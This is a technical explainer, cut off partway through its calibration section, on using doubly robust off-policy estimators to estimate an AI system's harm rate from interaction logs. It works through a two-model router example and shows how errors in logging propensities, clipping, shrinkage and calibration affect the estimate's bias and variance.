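# Doubly robust estimates of an AI system's harm rate from logs: errors in the logging probabilities and what calibration repairs

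## What a harm-rate estimate from logs needs

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how one decision rule would perform, using records of decisions that a different rule made. A website can use it to judge a new way of choosing advertisements without first trying it on visitors. Similarly, the operator of an AI system can use logs of past interactions, some of which ended in harm, to estimate how often another model, or another configuration of the same model, would have caused harm on the same traffic. A live trial could also measure this, but it would expose users to more harm if the candidate turned out to be worse.

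The doubly robust estimator is a standard tool for estimating harm rates from logs. It combines a model that predicts harm with weights built from propensities, the probabilities with which the logged choices were made. Those probabilities are often wrong, and one remedy is to calibrate them by adjusting them until they match the frequencies in the logs. Whether calibration makes the estimate accurate in samples of realistic size, and its confidence intervals valid in large ones, depends a lot on what was wrong with the original probabilities.

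### When a plain average is enough

The harm rate of a system is the expected share of interactions that end in a defined harm when that system answers. The harm may be a property of the output, such as a reply that breaks a content policy, or something that happens to the user afterwards. The system may be the bare model or the model with all its filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates the expected proportion of all the bare model's outputs that violate a given policy category, without accounting for other safeguards. For harassment, it estimates that 99.9534% of outputs comply, a harm rate of 0.0466%, or 466 in a million.

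The definition of a harm rate also specifies the traffic it covers. Developers publish failure rates on prompts that they selected for difficulty, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that such error rates do not represent average production traffic. These rates help compare models, but they are not harm rates because they cover different traffic.

If the logs come from the system being evaluated, on the traffic of interest, and someone has labelled every record as harmful or harmless, the operator doesn't need propensities. The harm rate is estimated by dividing the number of harmful records by the total. For example, 2,900 harmful records out of a million give a rate of 0.0029, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.0001.

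Propensities matter when the system being evaluated differs from the one that produced the logs, or when only some records are labelled and those records are not a simple random sample. In either case, some of the outcomes needed for the average are missing, and they may differ systematically from the recorded ones.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant uses two models, A and B. One prompt in ten is sensitive (questions about medication or self-harm, say) and the rest are ordinary. A router randomly chooses which model answers each prompt, with a 10% chance of choosing B for a sensitive prompt and a 50% chance for an ordinary one. Model B causes harm on 2% of sensitive prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. The operator is thinking of retiring A and wants to know what the harm rate would be if B answered every prompt.

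In the usual vocabulary the router is the logging policy, the rule, partly random, that made the choices recorded in the logs. "Always B" is the target policy, the rule whose harm rate the operator wants to estimate. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy made the recorded choice in that context, so B's propensity is 0.1 on a sensitive prompt and 0.5 on an ordinary one. The true harm rate of the target policy is

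0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0020 + 0.0009 = 0.0029.

The operator does not know B's harm rates and has only the logs. In a million interactions they would contain, on average, these counts:

| | Sensitive | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answered by B | 10,000 | 450,000 | 460,000 |
| Harms among B's answers | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Weight of each B record | 10 | 2 | |
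| Weighted harms | 2,000 | 900 | 2,900 |

The raw rate in B's logs is 650 / 460,000, or about 0.0014, which is less than half the true rate. The router kept most of the sensitive prompts away from B, so they make up about 2% of B's records but 10% of all traffic.

Weighting corrects this. A record's importance weight is the target policy's probability of the logged choice divided by its propensity. "Always B" chooses B with probability 1, so a sensitive record from B has weight 1 / 0.1 = 10 and an ordinary one has weight 1 / 0.5 = 2. Each sensitive record from B represents ten sensitive prompts, nine of which went to A. The weighted harms total 2,900 in a million interactions, so the estimated harm rate is 0.0029.

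The distortion can run in the other direction. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that assigns harder queries to a larger model, so a raw comparison of logged outcomes makes the larger model look worse than it is.

Even with perfect propensities, weighting works only if two conditions hold. The first is overlap, the degree to which the logs contain the choices that the target policy would make. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) assumes a minimal version, in which any choice that the target policy might make in a context must have had some chance under the logging policy. If the router never sent a sensitive prompt to B, there would be no sensitive B records to weight up, and the weighted harms divided by all interactions would settle on 0.0009. More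 records would not correct this. Thin overlap is a milder form of the same problem. In the table, 10,000 sensitive records, about 2% of B's logs, supply 2,000 of the 2,900 weighted harms, so much of the estimate depends on 200 observed harms.

The other condition is that there is no confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects both the logged choice and the harm. Suppose the router had access to whether a prompt was sensitive, but the log did not record it. The operator would find that B answered 46% of all prompts, weight every B record by 1 / 0.46, and get 0.0014 again. Nothing in the log would look wrong. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a version in which users pick the model themselves. A user who likes concise prose may choose a model known for that style and also rate its answers more favourably.

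### Which choice the propensity belongs to

In the example, the logged choice is which model answered. Real logs contain at least two other things that an analyst might treat as the choice: the text of the reply and the decision to send a record for review. Each has its own propensity, which the operator obtains in a different way.

When a router chooses the model, the best case is that it randomises on purpose and saves its probabilities. The router in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) turns scores for K candidate answers into probabilities, then mixes in a small uniform share ε so that every candidate has a probability of at least ε/K. With two candidates and ε = 0.1, no propensity falls below 0.05 and no weight exceeds 20. The saved number has to be the probability at the moment of the decision, because routers can change. OpenAI's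 *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that picked a model by conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent. OpenAI kept retraining it on signals such as users switching models, so the propensity for the same prompt can change from one month to the next.

Many deployed routing rules are probably less convenient than this. Willison (2025) reproduces a note in which Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, described a test of routing sensitive and emotional messages to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI later removed the general GPT-5 router for free users and those on the $5 plan, and gave them a fast model by default. A fixed default involves no random draw whose probability could be logged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation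 with Fable 5* says that automated classifiers check every request to that model. When they block one, an Opus model may answer instead, with a label naming the model that answered. The label makes the choice visible, but if such a classifier applies a fixed threshold, the first model's propensity on blocked requests is zero, and overlap fails on the requests that matter most for safety.

An analyst who lacks the classifier's score can still fit a model to such logs and get propensities of 0.1 or 0.3. These are legitimate probabilities given what the log contains, but weighting by them is valid only if the missing score is unrelated to harm after accounting for the logged context, which is implausible for a safety classifier. The same caution applies whenever users choose the model, because the operator must then estimate the propensity from recorded context.

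If the choice is the text itself, the propensity is the probability that the logging model gave to the whole reply. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these probabilities across the reply gives the propensity. The serving software can save it. If it wasn't saved, an operator who still has the same model and sampling settings can recompute it by running the logged text back through the model. Neither may be possible for a model behind another company's interface. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, note that response likelihoods are often unavailable for such black-box models and propose a method that does not need them.

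Exact text propensities do not make the importance weights usable. *The Replay Gap* (2026) explains that the possible actions are unbounded text, so the logging model gives almost no probability to most of what the target would write. Small differences in token probabilities compound over a reply. If the target gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9 and the logging model gives each 0.8, the weight is (0.9 / 0.8) to the power 200, or about 17 billion. An operator who has the target model can avoid these weights by generating fresh replies to logged prompts, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.4 figures. However, the fresh replies need fresh labels, and what happened to a user after the original reply cannot be used as the outcome of a new one.

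Selective review is easiest to handle when the operator chooses records at random with known probabilities. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that scores images and their accompanying text for low quality. Items that score at or above a threshold go to human reviewers by default. Items below it pass automatically, and their labels come mainly from audits of a sample. The system records each item's audit probability and weights the item by its inverse, so an item audited with probability 0.02 would count as fifty. The model being evaluated stays the same. The target policy is in effect "review everything", and the estimate has to account for the missing labels of unreviewed records. When annotators choose what to label, the probability is not recorded and has to be estimated. Frauen and colleagues mention annotators who are less likely to rate especially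 difficult or lengthy examples.

One record can depend on more than one of these choices. If B answers a sensitive prompt with probability 0.1 and a reviewer then reads the record with probability 0.05, the chance of having a labelled B answer is 0.005, so the record has weight 200.

### Three estimators

Each of the n records contains a context x, a logged choice a, and an outcome y, which is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. The target policy's probability of choice a is π(a | x), the propensity is e(a | x), and the importance weight is their ratio, w = π(a | x) / e(a | x). An outcome model m(x, a) predicts the probability of harm from context and choice, and m(x, π) is its average prediction over the choices the target policy would make in context x.

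The first estimator uses the outcome model alone:

(1/n) Σᵢ m(xᵢ, π)

The direct method, as Dudík and colleagues call it, estimates the harm rate from a model's predictions. In the running example, the operator would fit the model to B's records and average its predictions over all million prompts, including those that A answered. The estimate has low variance but depends on the model's accuracy. Because the fitting doesn't account for the target policy, the model may be accurate where the logs are dense and poor where the target policy would send most of its traffic. A model that ignored sensitivity would predict B's pooled rate of 0.0014 for every prompt, so the estimate would also be 0.0014.

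Inverse propensity weighting makes no attempt to model harm:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

This is the calculation in the table. It is unbiased if the propensities are right and the two conditions above hold, but it can have high variance because a few records with tiny propensities can dominate the sum. Kang and Schafer (2008) point out in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n often improves precision.

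The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted average of the outcome model's errors to its average prediction:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Under "always B", every record that A answered has a weight of zero. The estimate therefore uses a prediction for every prompt, but prediction errors only from the records that B answered.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is consistent if either the outcome model or the propensities are right, meaning that it converges on the true value as records accumulate. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* builds it from the fact that the true average outcome equals the average prediction plus the average error of the predictions. This holds for any outcome model, but the errors are visible only where the logging policy made the relevant choice. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero in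 every context, so they still average zero when multiplied by wrong weights. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors from the logs recover the average error over all the traffic, and adding this to the average prediction cancels the model's average error.

The example shows both halves. Take the bad outcome model that predicts 0.0014 for every prompt, with the correct propensities. On sensitive prompts it is too low by 0.0186, and on ordinary ones it is too high by 0.0004. Correct weights restore the two groups to their true shares, and the estimate is

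0.0014 + 0.10 × 0.0186 − 0.90 × 0.0004 = 0.0014 + 0.00186 − 0.00036 = 0.0029.

If the outcome model is correct but the propensity is wrongly set to 0.46 for all prompts, the estimate stays at 0.0029. The average prediction is already 0.0029, and the prediction errors cancel within each group whatever the weights. With both the bad outcome model and the flat propensity, the estimate falls back to about 0.0014. In general, the bias is an average of the product of the outcome model's error and the propensity's error, so it is zero when either error is zero.

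An unrecorded confounder makes both the logging probabilities and the outcome model unreliable, because both rely on the same recorded context. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) lists two requirements for an unbiased estimate from non-experimental data: the data must include every relevant covariate, and the adjustment model must be correct. Doubly robust methods relax only the second requirement.

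### From sample surveys to logged decisions

The parts of the doubly robust estimator are older than its name. Horvitz and Thompson proposed inverse-probability weights for sample surveys in 1952. A survey's designer knows the selection probabilities because the designer sets them, much like an operator who runs a lottery for audits. Kang and Schafer trace the weighted correction of a regression's errors to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who introduced it for surveys in 1976. They note that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently arrived at a more general version in 1994, for regression with incomplete data.

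According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins observed in 1999 that the 1994 estimator was doubly robust. *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust* (2023) traces the first example for confounding to a 1992 article by Robins and colleagues, who noted the property but did not name it. The term "double robustness" followed in 2000.

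Evaluating a policy from logs is a missing-data problem, much like handling missing survey answers, because a log contains only the outcome of the choice that the logging policy made. Murphy, van der Laan and Robins had a doubly robust estimator for rules of medical treatment in 2001, and Dudík, Langford and Li applied the technique to logged machine decisions in 2011. It suits advertising, where a site learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another. In a longer paper, Dudík and colleagues drop the assumption that either the propensities or the outcome model is exactly right, and show how errors in each affect the estimate. They also distinguish propensities that an analyst must estimate from "perfect logging", in which the system saved the true probabilities. Even in Web search and advertising, where operators know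 their own past policy fairly well, they found that engineering constraints rarely allow a perfect estimate of it.

### Calibrated propensities

Estimated propensities are seldom exact, so a weaker standard, calibration, is useful. Propensities are calibrated if, among the records given probability p, the logging policy made the choice a fraction p of the time. For example, if a fitted model puts B's propensity at 0.2 on 10,000 prompts, B should have answered about 2,000 of them. Propensity calibration adjusts the probabilities to meet this standard. Judge calibration separately adjusts an automatic judge's harm scores to match trusted labels, and an estimate may need both.

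Calibration is easier to achieve than correctness. The flat propensity of 0.46 is perfectly calibrated because B answered 46% of all prompts, but it is the wrong probability for every prompt.

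## How wrong propensities bias and destabilise the doubly robust estimate

The damage from a wrong propensity depends on how wrong the outcome model is in the same contexts, and on whether the propensity is too high or too low.

### Bias as a product of two errors

Let e(a | x) be the true propensity, as before, and ê(a | x) the value the operator uses. Let h(x, a) be the true probability of harm, and Δ(x, a) = m(x, a) − h(x, a) the outcome model's error. Assume the operator fitted m and ê on separate data, so that neither depends on the records in the estimate.

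A record with context x contributes

m(x, π) + [π(a | x) / ê(a | x)] · (y − m(x, a)).

The logging policy makes choice a with probability e(a | x), and harm follows with probability h(x, a). Averaging over both gives

m(x, π) + Σₐ e(a | x) · [π(a | x) / ê(a | x)] · (h(x, a) − m(x, a)).

The last bracket is −Δ, and m(x, π) is the sum of π(a | x) · m(x, a) over the choices. Substituting h + Δ for m and collecting terms gives

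Σₐ π(a | x) · [h(x, a) + (1 − e(a | x) / ê(a | x)) · Δ(x, a)].

The h part is the true harm rate in that context, and the rest is bias. Over all traffic,

bias = the average, under the target policy, of (1 − e/ê) · Δ.

Dudík and colleagues prove this result, and credit Vansteelandt, Bekaert and Claeskens (2012) with the case where the logging policy stays fixed over time. The formula also covers the other two estimators. Setting e/ê to zero removes the correction and leaves the bias of the direct method, which is the average of Δ. Setting m to zero gives inverse propensity weighting, where the whole harm probability replaces the model's error.

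In the running example, suppose the outcome model predicts 1% harm instead of 2% when B answers a sensitive prompt, and is right on ordinary prompts. Δ is then −0.01 on a tenth of the traffic, and the direct method gives 0.0019 instead of 0.0029. With the correct propensity of 0.1, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.0029. If the operator doubles the sensitive propensity to 0.2, the bias is

0.10 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) × (−0.01) = −0.0005,

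and the estimate averages 0.0024. If the operator halves it to 0.05, the bias is

0.10 × (1 − 0.1/0.05) × (−0.01) = +0.0010,

and the estimate averages 0.0039. Weighting alone would turn the same two mistakes into 0.0019 and 0.0049. Those errors are twice as large, because the outcome model had already captured half of the harm on sensitive prompts.

Dudík and colleagues also show that the bias is at most the largest value of |1 − e/ê| times the outcome model's average absolute error. Even a small bound can be large relative to the rate of a rare harm. If |1 − e/ê| is at most 0.2 and the average model error is 0.001, the bias is at most 0.0002, which is 7% of a harm rate of 0.0029.

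### Why underestimates do more damage

When a propensity is too high, e/ê lies between 0 and 1, so the correction is too weak, but the bias in that context can't exceed the direct method's. When a propensity is too low, e/ê has no upper bound. At half the true propensity, the estimate overshoots by exactly as much as the direct method undershot. Below half, the bias is larger than the direct method's, and the operator would do better to drop the correction in that context. A sensitive propensity of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would bring the average estimate to 0.0119, four times the true harm rate.

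Overestimates and underestimates of the propensity therefore don't cancel. If the operator estimated the sensitive propensity at 0.2 half the time and at 0.05 the other half, the harm estimates would average 0.00315.

Tan (2017), in *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data*, emphasises that the relative error of the propensity is what matters. Estimating a true propensity of 0.05 as 0.005 is an absolute error of only 0.045, but it raises the weight from 20 to 200. The same absolute error at a propensity of 0.5 would raise the weight from 2 to 2.2. Tan fitted a slightly wrong logistic model to the same true propensities in three ways. The three fits had similar absolute errors, but their relative errors differed substantially where the true propensities were small. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a model, did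 worst. The fit that did best makes the weighted average of each covariate among the chosen records equal its average over all records. Tan calls this "calibrated" estimation, but it differs from propensity calibration.

Small propensities are also the hardest to estimate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, estimated logging probabilities with a neural network on KuaiRec, a large recommendation data set. Items that appeared less often in the logs had lower estimated probabilities and wider confidence intervals, so the largest weights tend to be estimated from the least data.

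### Variance when the propensities are right

Exact propensities remove the bias but leave the variance. For a target policy that always makes one definite choice in each context, such as "always B", Dudík and colleagues show that n times the variance of the doubly robust estimate is

Var[h + (1 − e/ê)Δ] + E[(e/ê²) · h(1 − h)] + E[(e(1 − e)/ê²) · Δ²],

with every quantity taken at the target's choice. When ê = e this becomes

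Var[h] + E[h(1 − h)/e] + E[((1 − e)/e) · Δ²].

Var[h] reflects variation in traffic, because some prompts carry more risk than others and a sample may contain more or fewer of them. E[h(1 − h)/e] reflects the randomness in whether harm follows an answer, which remains even when the answer's risk is known exactly. Small propensities make this term larger. The Δ² term is the variance added by the outcome model's errors, and it is zero if the model is right or if the logging policy always makes the target's choice.

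The running example gives these values with correct propensities:

| | Weighting alone | Outcome model predicting 1% on sensitive prompts | Perfect outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in traffic | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Chance in the harm | 0.02140 | 0.02140 | 0.02140 |
| Outcome-model error | 0.00036 | 0.00009 | 0 |
| Total | 0.02179 | 0.02152 | 0.02143 |
| Standard error, 100,000 records | 0.000467 | 0.000464 | 0.000463 |

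The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.00047. If the operator had instead gathered 100,000 records under "always B", the standard error would have been 0.00017. The logs therefore give about the same precision as 13,000 such records. A common formula for effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 36,000. That figure is too high here because the formula doesn't take outcomes into account, and the harms are concentrated among the records with the largest weights.

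Even a perfect outcome model barely reduces the variance here. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, explain that when outcomes are noisy, even perfect predictions differ from individual outcomes, and large weights multiply these errors. Harm either happens or doesn't, so a correct prediction of 2% is still off by 0.98 whenever harm occurs, and on a sensitive prompt that error is multiplied by 10. For a rare harm like this one, the outcome model mainly protects against bias. It would reduce the variance much more if context and choice nearly determined the outcome.

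Because harms are rare, the error is also large relative to the harm rate. In a simple sample, the relative standard error of a rare rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of harms. Under "always B", the operator would expect 290 harms in 100,000 records, which gives a relative error of about 6%. The estimate from the logs would depend mostly on about 20 harmful answers to sensitive prompts. Chance alone moves a count of 20 by four or five, and each of those harms has a weight of ten, so the relative error is about 16%.

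If every harm were ten times rarer, the relative error would be about 51%. The operator would expect two harmful sensitive answers from B, and about one log in seven would contain none. In those logs, the weighted estimate would average 0.00009, while the true rate would be 0.00029.

Wrong propensities change the variance as well as the bias. The next table uses the outcome model that predicts 1% on sensitive prompts, again with 100,000 records. Its last column gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared distance from the truth), which combines bias and variance.

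| Propensity used on sensitive prompts | True ÷ used | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.00014 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0024 | 0.00026 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 1 | 0.0029 | 0.00046 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.0039 | 0.00090 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0119 | 0.0044 | 0.0100 |

A tenfold underestimate does about eleven times the damage of a tenfold overestimate. But overestimates are also dangerous, because they make the result look precise. Kang and Schafer's rule of thumb is that confidence intervals begin to deteriorate once the bias exceeds about 40% of the standard error. With a propensity of 0.2, the bias is nearly twice the standard error. More records would make this worse, because they shrink the standard error but not the bias.

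### Weights over several turns

Suppose the router draws a model again at every turn, and the harm may depend on the whole conversation. The weight of a conversation is then the product of the weights at each turn. If a sensitive conversation stays sensitive throughout, its weight under "always B" is 10 after one turn, 1,000 after three and 100,000 after five. Of 10,000 sensitive conversations, B would answer every turn in about 1,000 if they had one turn each, and in about ten if they had three. With five turns, the expected number is 0.1, so most logs would contain no usable sensitive conversation.

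*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) notes that the variance of importance weighting grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the log records the turn at which harm occurred, the operator can reduce this variance without adding bias by weighting a harm at turn three using only the weights from the first three turns, since later choices can't have caused it. A router that picks one model for the whole conversation avoids this growth, because the conversation then has a single propensity.

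Propensity errors also multiply across turns. If the operator's propensity is 20% too low at each of five turns, the weight after the fifth is too large by a factor of 1.25⁵, or about three. In the doubly robust version that Farajtabar and colleagues analyse, the bias at each turn is the product of that turn's propensity error, its outcome-model error and the ratios e/ê from all earlier turns. A good outcome model still helps, but the compounded propensity errors multiply whatever error it has left. Errors in token probabilities multiply in the same way within a single reply.

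### Two slightly wrong models

Double robustness protects an operator who gets either the outcome model or the propensity model right. In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and Kang and Schafer simulated this case. The true mean outcome in their data was 210, and about half of the outcomes were missing. Four hidden variables determined both the outcomes and the chance of observing them. The analyst saw only nonlinear transformations of these variables and used them to fit a standard linear outcome model and logistic propensity model.

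Both wrong models looked trustworthy. In a sample of 200 records, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance in the observed outcomes, and the usual checks gave little reason to change the propensity model. Each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the corresponding correct model.

With both models wrong, the outcome model alone had a root mean squared error of 1.72 over 1,000 samples of 1,000 records, while the doubly robust estimate's was 157.21. A few samples accounted for much of that error, since the doubly robust estimate's median error was 5.32, against 1.15 for the outcome model alone. More data didn't help, as the doubly robust estimate's root mean squared error was 12.96 with only 200 records per sample. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one." When at least one of the two models was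 right, the doubly robust estimate's root mean squared error stayed below 1.8 in samples of 1,000.

The replies disputed how widely this warning applies. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and traced the failure to highly variable weights. In one sample, the doubly robust estimate of a mean of 210 was −2,213 because the fitted propensity model gave a single record a weight of 17,068 instead of the correct 38.7. In a log of 100,000 interactions, one harmful answer with a weight of 17,068 would add 0.17 to the estimated harm rate. Removing the two worst samples reduced the variance of the doubly robust estimate from about 6,850 to 890, still far above the variance of about 2 for the outcome model alone.

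Robins and colleagues also argued that the example happened to favour the outcome model, whether through luck or "cherry-picking". They reversed the example by hiding the outcomes that had been observed and revealing the ones that had been missing. With both models wrong, every doubly robust estimator they tried then had less bias and lower mean squared error than the outcome model alone.

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, rejected the charge of cherry-picking. They had chosen the simulation's features beforehand, to resemble a study of dieting and body mass among adolescent girls, and had expected doubly robust methods to perform best. They said they were not arguing against those methods in general, or for routinely relying on an outcome model. They also showed that the outcome model had done so well because its predictions for the missing outcomes were too high in some regions and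 too low in others, so the errors nearly cancelled. An operator can't count on an outcome model's errors cancelling in this way.

Tan (2007) points out in *Comment* that an outcome model extrapolates implicitly to cases unlike those it was fitted on, whereas large weights make the uncertainty explicit. An operator who responds to a weight of 17,068 by using the outcome model alone is still extrapolating, but no longer sees the large weight that signalled the uncertainty.

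For data with such variable weights, Robins and colleagues recommend either making no estimate or varying both models to see how much the answer moves. They sketch a test for the second option. A correct propensity model should give about the same answer in large samples when paired with different outcome models. In the running example, a propensity of 0.1 on sensitive prompts gives an average estimate of 0.0029 whether the outcome model predicts 0%, 1% or 2% harm on those prompts. With a propensity of 0.05, the average estimates are 0.0049, 0.0039 and 0.0029 respectively. The disagreement shows that the propensity is wrong, if the log is large enough to tell the disagreement from noise.

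### Repairs and the bias they accept

Most repairs limit the influence of large weights. The simplest is clipping, which replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. Clipping the sensitive weight from 10 to 5 is the same as raising the propensity from 0.1 to 0.2, so it gives the result in the second row of the table above, an average estimate of 0.0024 with a standard error of 0.00026. Dudík and colleagues mention that deliberately inflating propensities can reduce variance but adds bias, which depends on the quality of the outcome model.

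Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the size of the log. With 10,000 records, clipping at 5 would reduce the root mean squared error from about 0.0015 to 0.0010. With 100,000 records, it would increase the error slightly, because the bias stays at 0.0005 however many records there are. Clipping also pulls the estimate towards the outcome model's prediction on the prompts where B has answered least often. If the outcome model underpredicts harm on those prompts, clipping understates the harm rate.

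Su and colleagues derive clipping as the solution to a problem: minimise a bound on the mean squared error while assuming nothing about the quality of the outcome model. If the bound takes account of how well the outcome model fits, the solution is a smoother shrinkage, which replaces the weight w with

λw / (w² + λ).

The constant λ controls how much the weights shrink. Setting λ = 0 makes every weight zero, which leaves the direct method, while a very large λ gives the ordinary doubly robust estimate. With λ = 100, a weight of 2 becomes 1.92, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 1,000 becomes only 0.1. Clipping would set that last weight to the limit, whereas this formula reduces it almost to zero. Both methods bias the estimate by the average of the removed weight times the outcome model's error, so the bias they add is zero if the model is right.

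Su and colleagues choose λ from the data by minimising the estimated variance plus the square of an estimated limit on the bias. They tested two versions of this rule under 108 conditions, built from nine classification data sets. The more cautious version, which added twice the standard error to each bias limit, did best by a large margin when context and choice determined the outcome. It did considerably worse when outcomes were noisy, so they recommend the version without the addition. That recommendation suits harm outcomes, which are usually noisy.

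Self-normalising divides the weighted errors by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so any error that multiplies all the weights by the same factor cancels. An error confined to one group only partly cancels. With the sensitive propensity at 0.05, for example, self-normalising moves the large-sample estimate from 0.0039 to about 0.0037. It also introduces some bias in finite samples, as Farajtabar and colleagues note for weighting, but the estimate remains consistent if the propensities are right.

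It also limits absurd results. Robins and colleagues point out that with 1,000 records, one harmful outcome with a weight above 17,000 would put a plain weighted rate above 17, when no rate can exceed 1. Self-normalised weighting always stays between 0 and 1. A self-normalised doubly robust estimate can still leave that range, but its absolute value stays below 2 if the outcome model predicts valid probabilities. In their rerun of the Kang and Schafer simulation with both models wrong, self-normalising cut the root mean squared error from 84 to 14. Three other doubly robust versions, which change how the analyst fits one of the two models, brought it to between 2.8 and 3.8, against 1.7 for the outcome model alone. (The figure of 84, where Kang and Schafer had 157, shows how much a few extreme samples decide the result.)

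Kang and Schafer endorse a hybrid suggested by Tsiatis and Davidian, which uses weights where the propensity is moderate and the outcome model alone where it is small. The resulting bias comes from the outcome model's errors in the small-propensity region. If an operator's router keeps risky prompts away from B, that region contains much of the harm.

The More Robust Doubly Robust estimator of Farajtabar and colleagues keeps the same weights but fits the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate. For a target like "always B", the fit is weighted least squares in which each B record has weight (1 − e)/e². A sensitive record then gets weight 90 and an ordinary one 2, a ratio of 45 to 1, whereas weighting the fit by 1/e would give 5 to 1. The method adds no bias when the propensities are known, but when they are wrong, the same errors enter both the correction and the fit.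 An outcome model too simple to be right everywhere may then be wrong in the same contexts as the propensities.

The evidence for the variance-minimising fit is mixed. On PenDigits, a classification data set, with uniformly random logging, Farajtabar and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 0.0138 with this fit, against 0.0314 for a standard doubly robust estimate. Su and colleagues found that other ways of fitting the outcome model usually did better. With ordinary weights, the variance-minimising fit was statistically as good as the best in 65 of the 108 conditions, while a fit that used the importance weights themselves did so in 90. With shrunken weights, the variance-minimising fit was as good as the best in only 18. In any case, the method offers little for rare harms, because it can reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the outcome model's errors, which is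 0.4% of the total in the running example.

These repairs generally treat the propensity as exact. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead compute a confidence interval for each logging probability, then choose the weight that minimises a bound on the worst-case error within that interval. Records with large weights lose more influence as their propensities become less certain. They built the method to train recommendation policies, where a somewhat biased estimate can still lead to a better policy. A harm rate estimate has to be accurate itself, so an operator who uses the method would also have to account for the bias it adds.

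## What calibrated propensities guarantee and what they leave wrong

Propensity calibration changes the propensities, whereas clipping and shrinkage limit large weights whether or not those weights are correct. In *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) argue that a correct estimate requires calibrated propensities and prove several results about what calibration achieves.

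The target is again "always B", and a prompt's score, ê, is the estimated probability that B answers it. Among prompts with the same score, c is the share that B answered. The scores are calibrated if c equals ê at every score.

### When a miscalibrated score fails

Deshpande and Kuleshov's first theorem states that, for any miscalibrated score, some pattern of outcomes makes inverse propensity weighting converge on the wrong value. For example, suppose harm occurs only on prompts with a particular score ê, and B actually answers a different share of them, c. The estimate then converges to the true harm rate multiplied by c/ê. If the score is 0.2 but B answers 10% of those prompts, the estimate is half the true rate.

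Their version for the doubly robust estimator adds the condition that the outcome model is also wrong at the miscalibrated level. By the bias formula, if the model's error is a constant Δ at that level and zero elsewhere, the bias is the level's share of traffic times (1 − c/ê)Δ, which is zero when Δ is zero.

Calibration is therefore necessary for an estimator to be right under every pattern of harm. Under a single pattern, a miscalibrated score can still give the right estimate by luck. The table gives the average estimates in the running example, where the true harm rate is 0.0029. The doubly robust column uses the outcome model that is right on ordinary prompts but predicts 1% harm instead of 2% on sensitive ones.

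| Score on sensitive prompts | Score on ordinary prompts | Calibrated? | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | yes (correct) | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 0.46 | 0.46 | yes | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | no | 0.0013 | 0.0021 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | no | 0.0065 | 0.0029 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | no | 0.0108 | 0.0069 |

Calibration can make a particular estimate worse. A score of 0.10 for every prompt is badly miscalibrated, since B answered 46% of them, yet the doubly robust estimate is exactly right. The score is correct on sensitive prompts, where the outcome model is wrong, and the outcome model is correct everywhere else. Recalibrating would change the score to 0.46 and move the estimate from the correct 0.0029 to 0.0021. An operator would have no way of knowing that the original score gave the right estimate.

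### Why calibration is not enough

The constant score of 0.46 is perfectly calibrated, and both estimates that use it are too low. Deshpande and Kuleshov acknowledge in an appendix that a model giving everyone the overall treatment rate is calibrated but can't estimate treatment effects accurately.

The bias formula shows what remains. The bias is the average of (1 − e/ê)Δ, where e is the true propensity. Consider only the prompts that share one score. If the score is calibrated, their true propensities average ê, so the average of (ê − e)Δ among them is minus the covariance between e and Δ. Dividing by the score and averaging over all levels gives

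bias = −E[ Cov(e, Δ | ê) / ê ].

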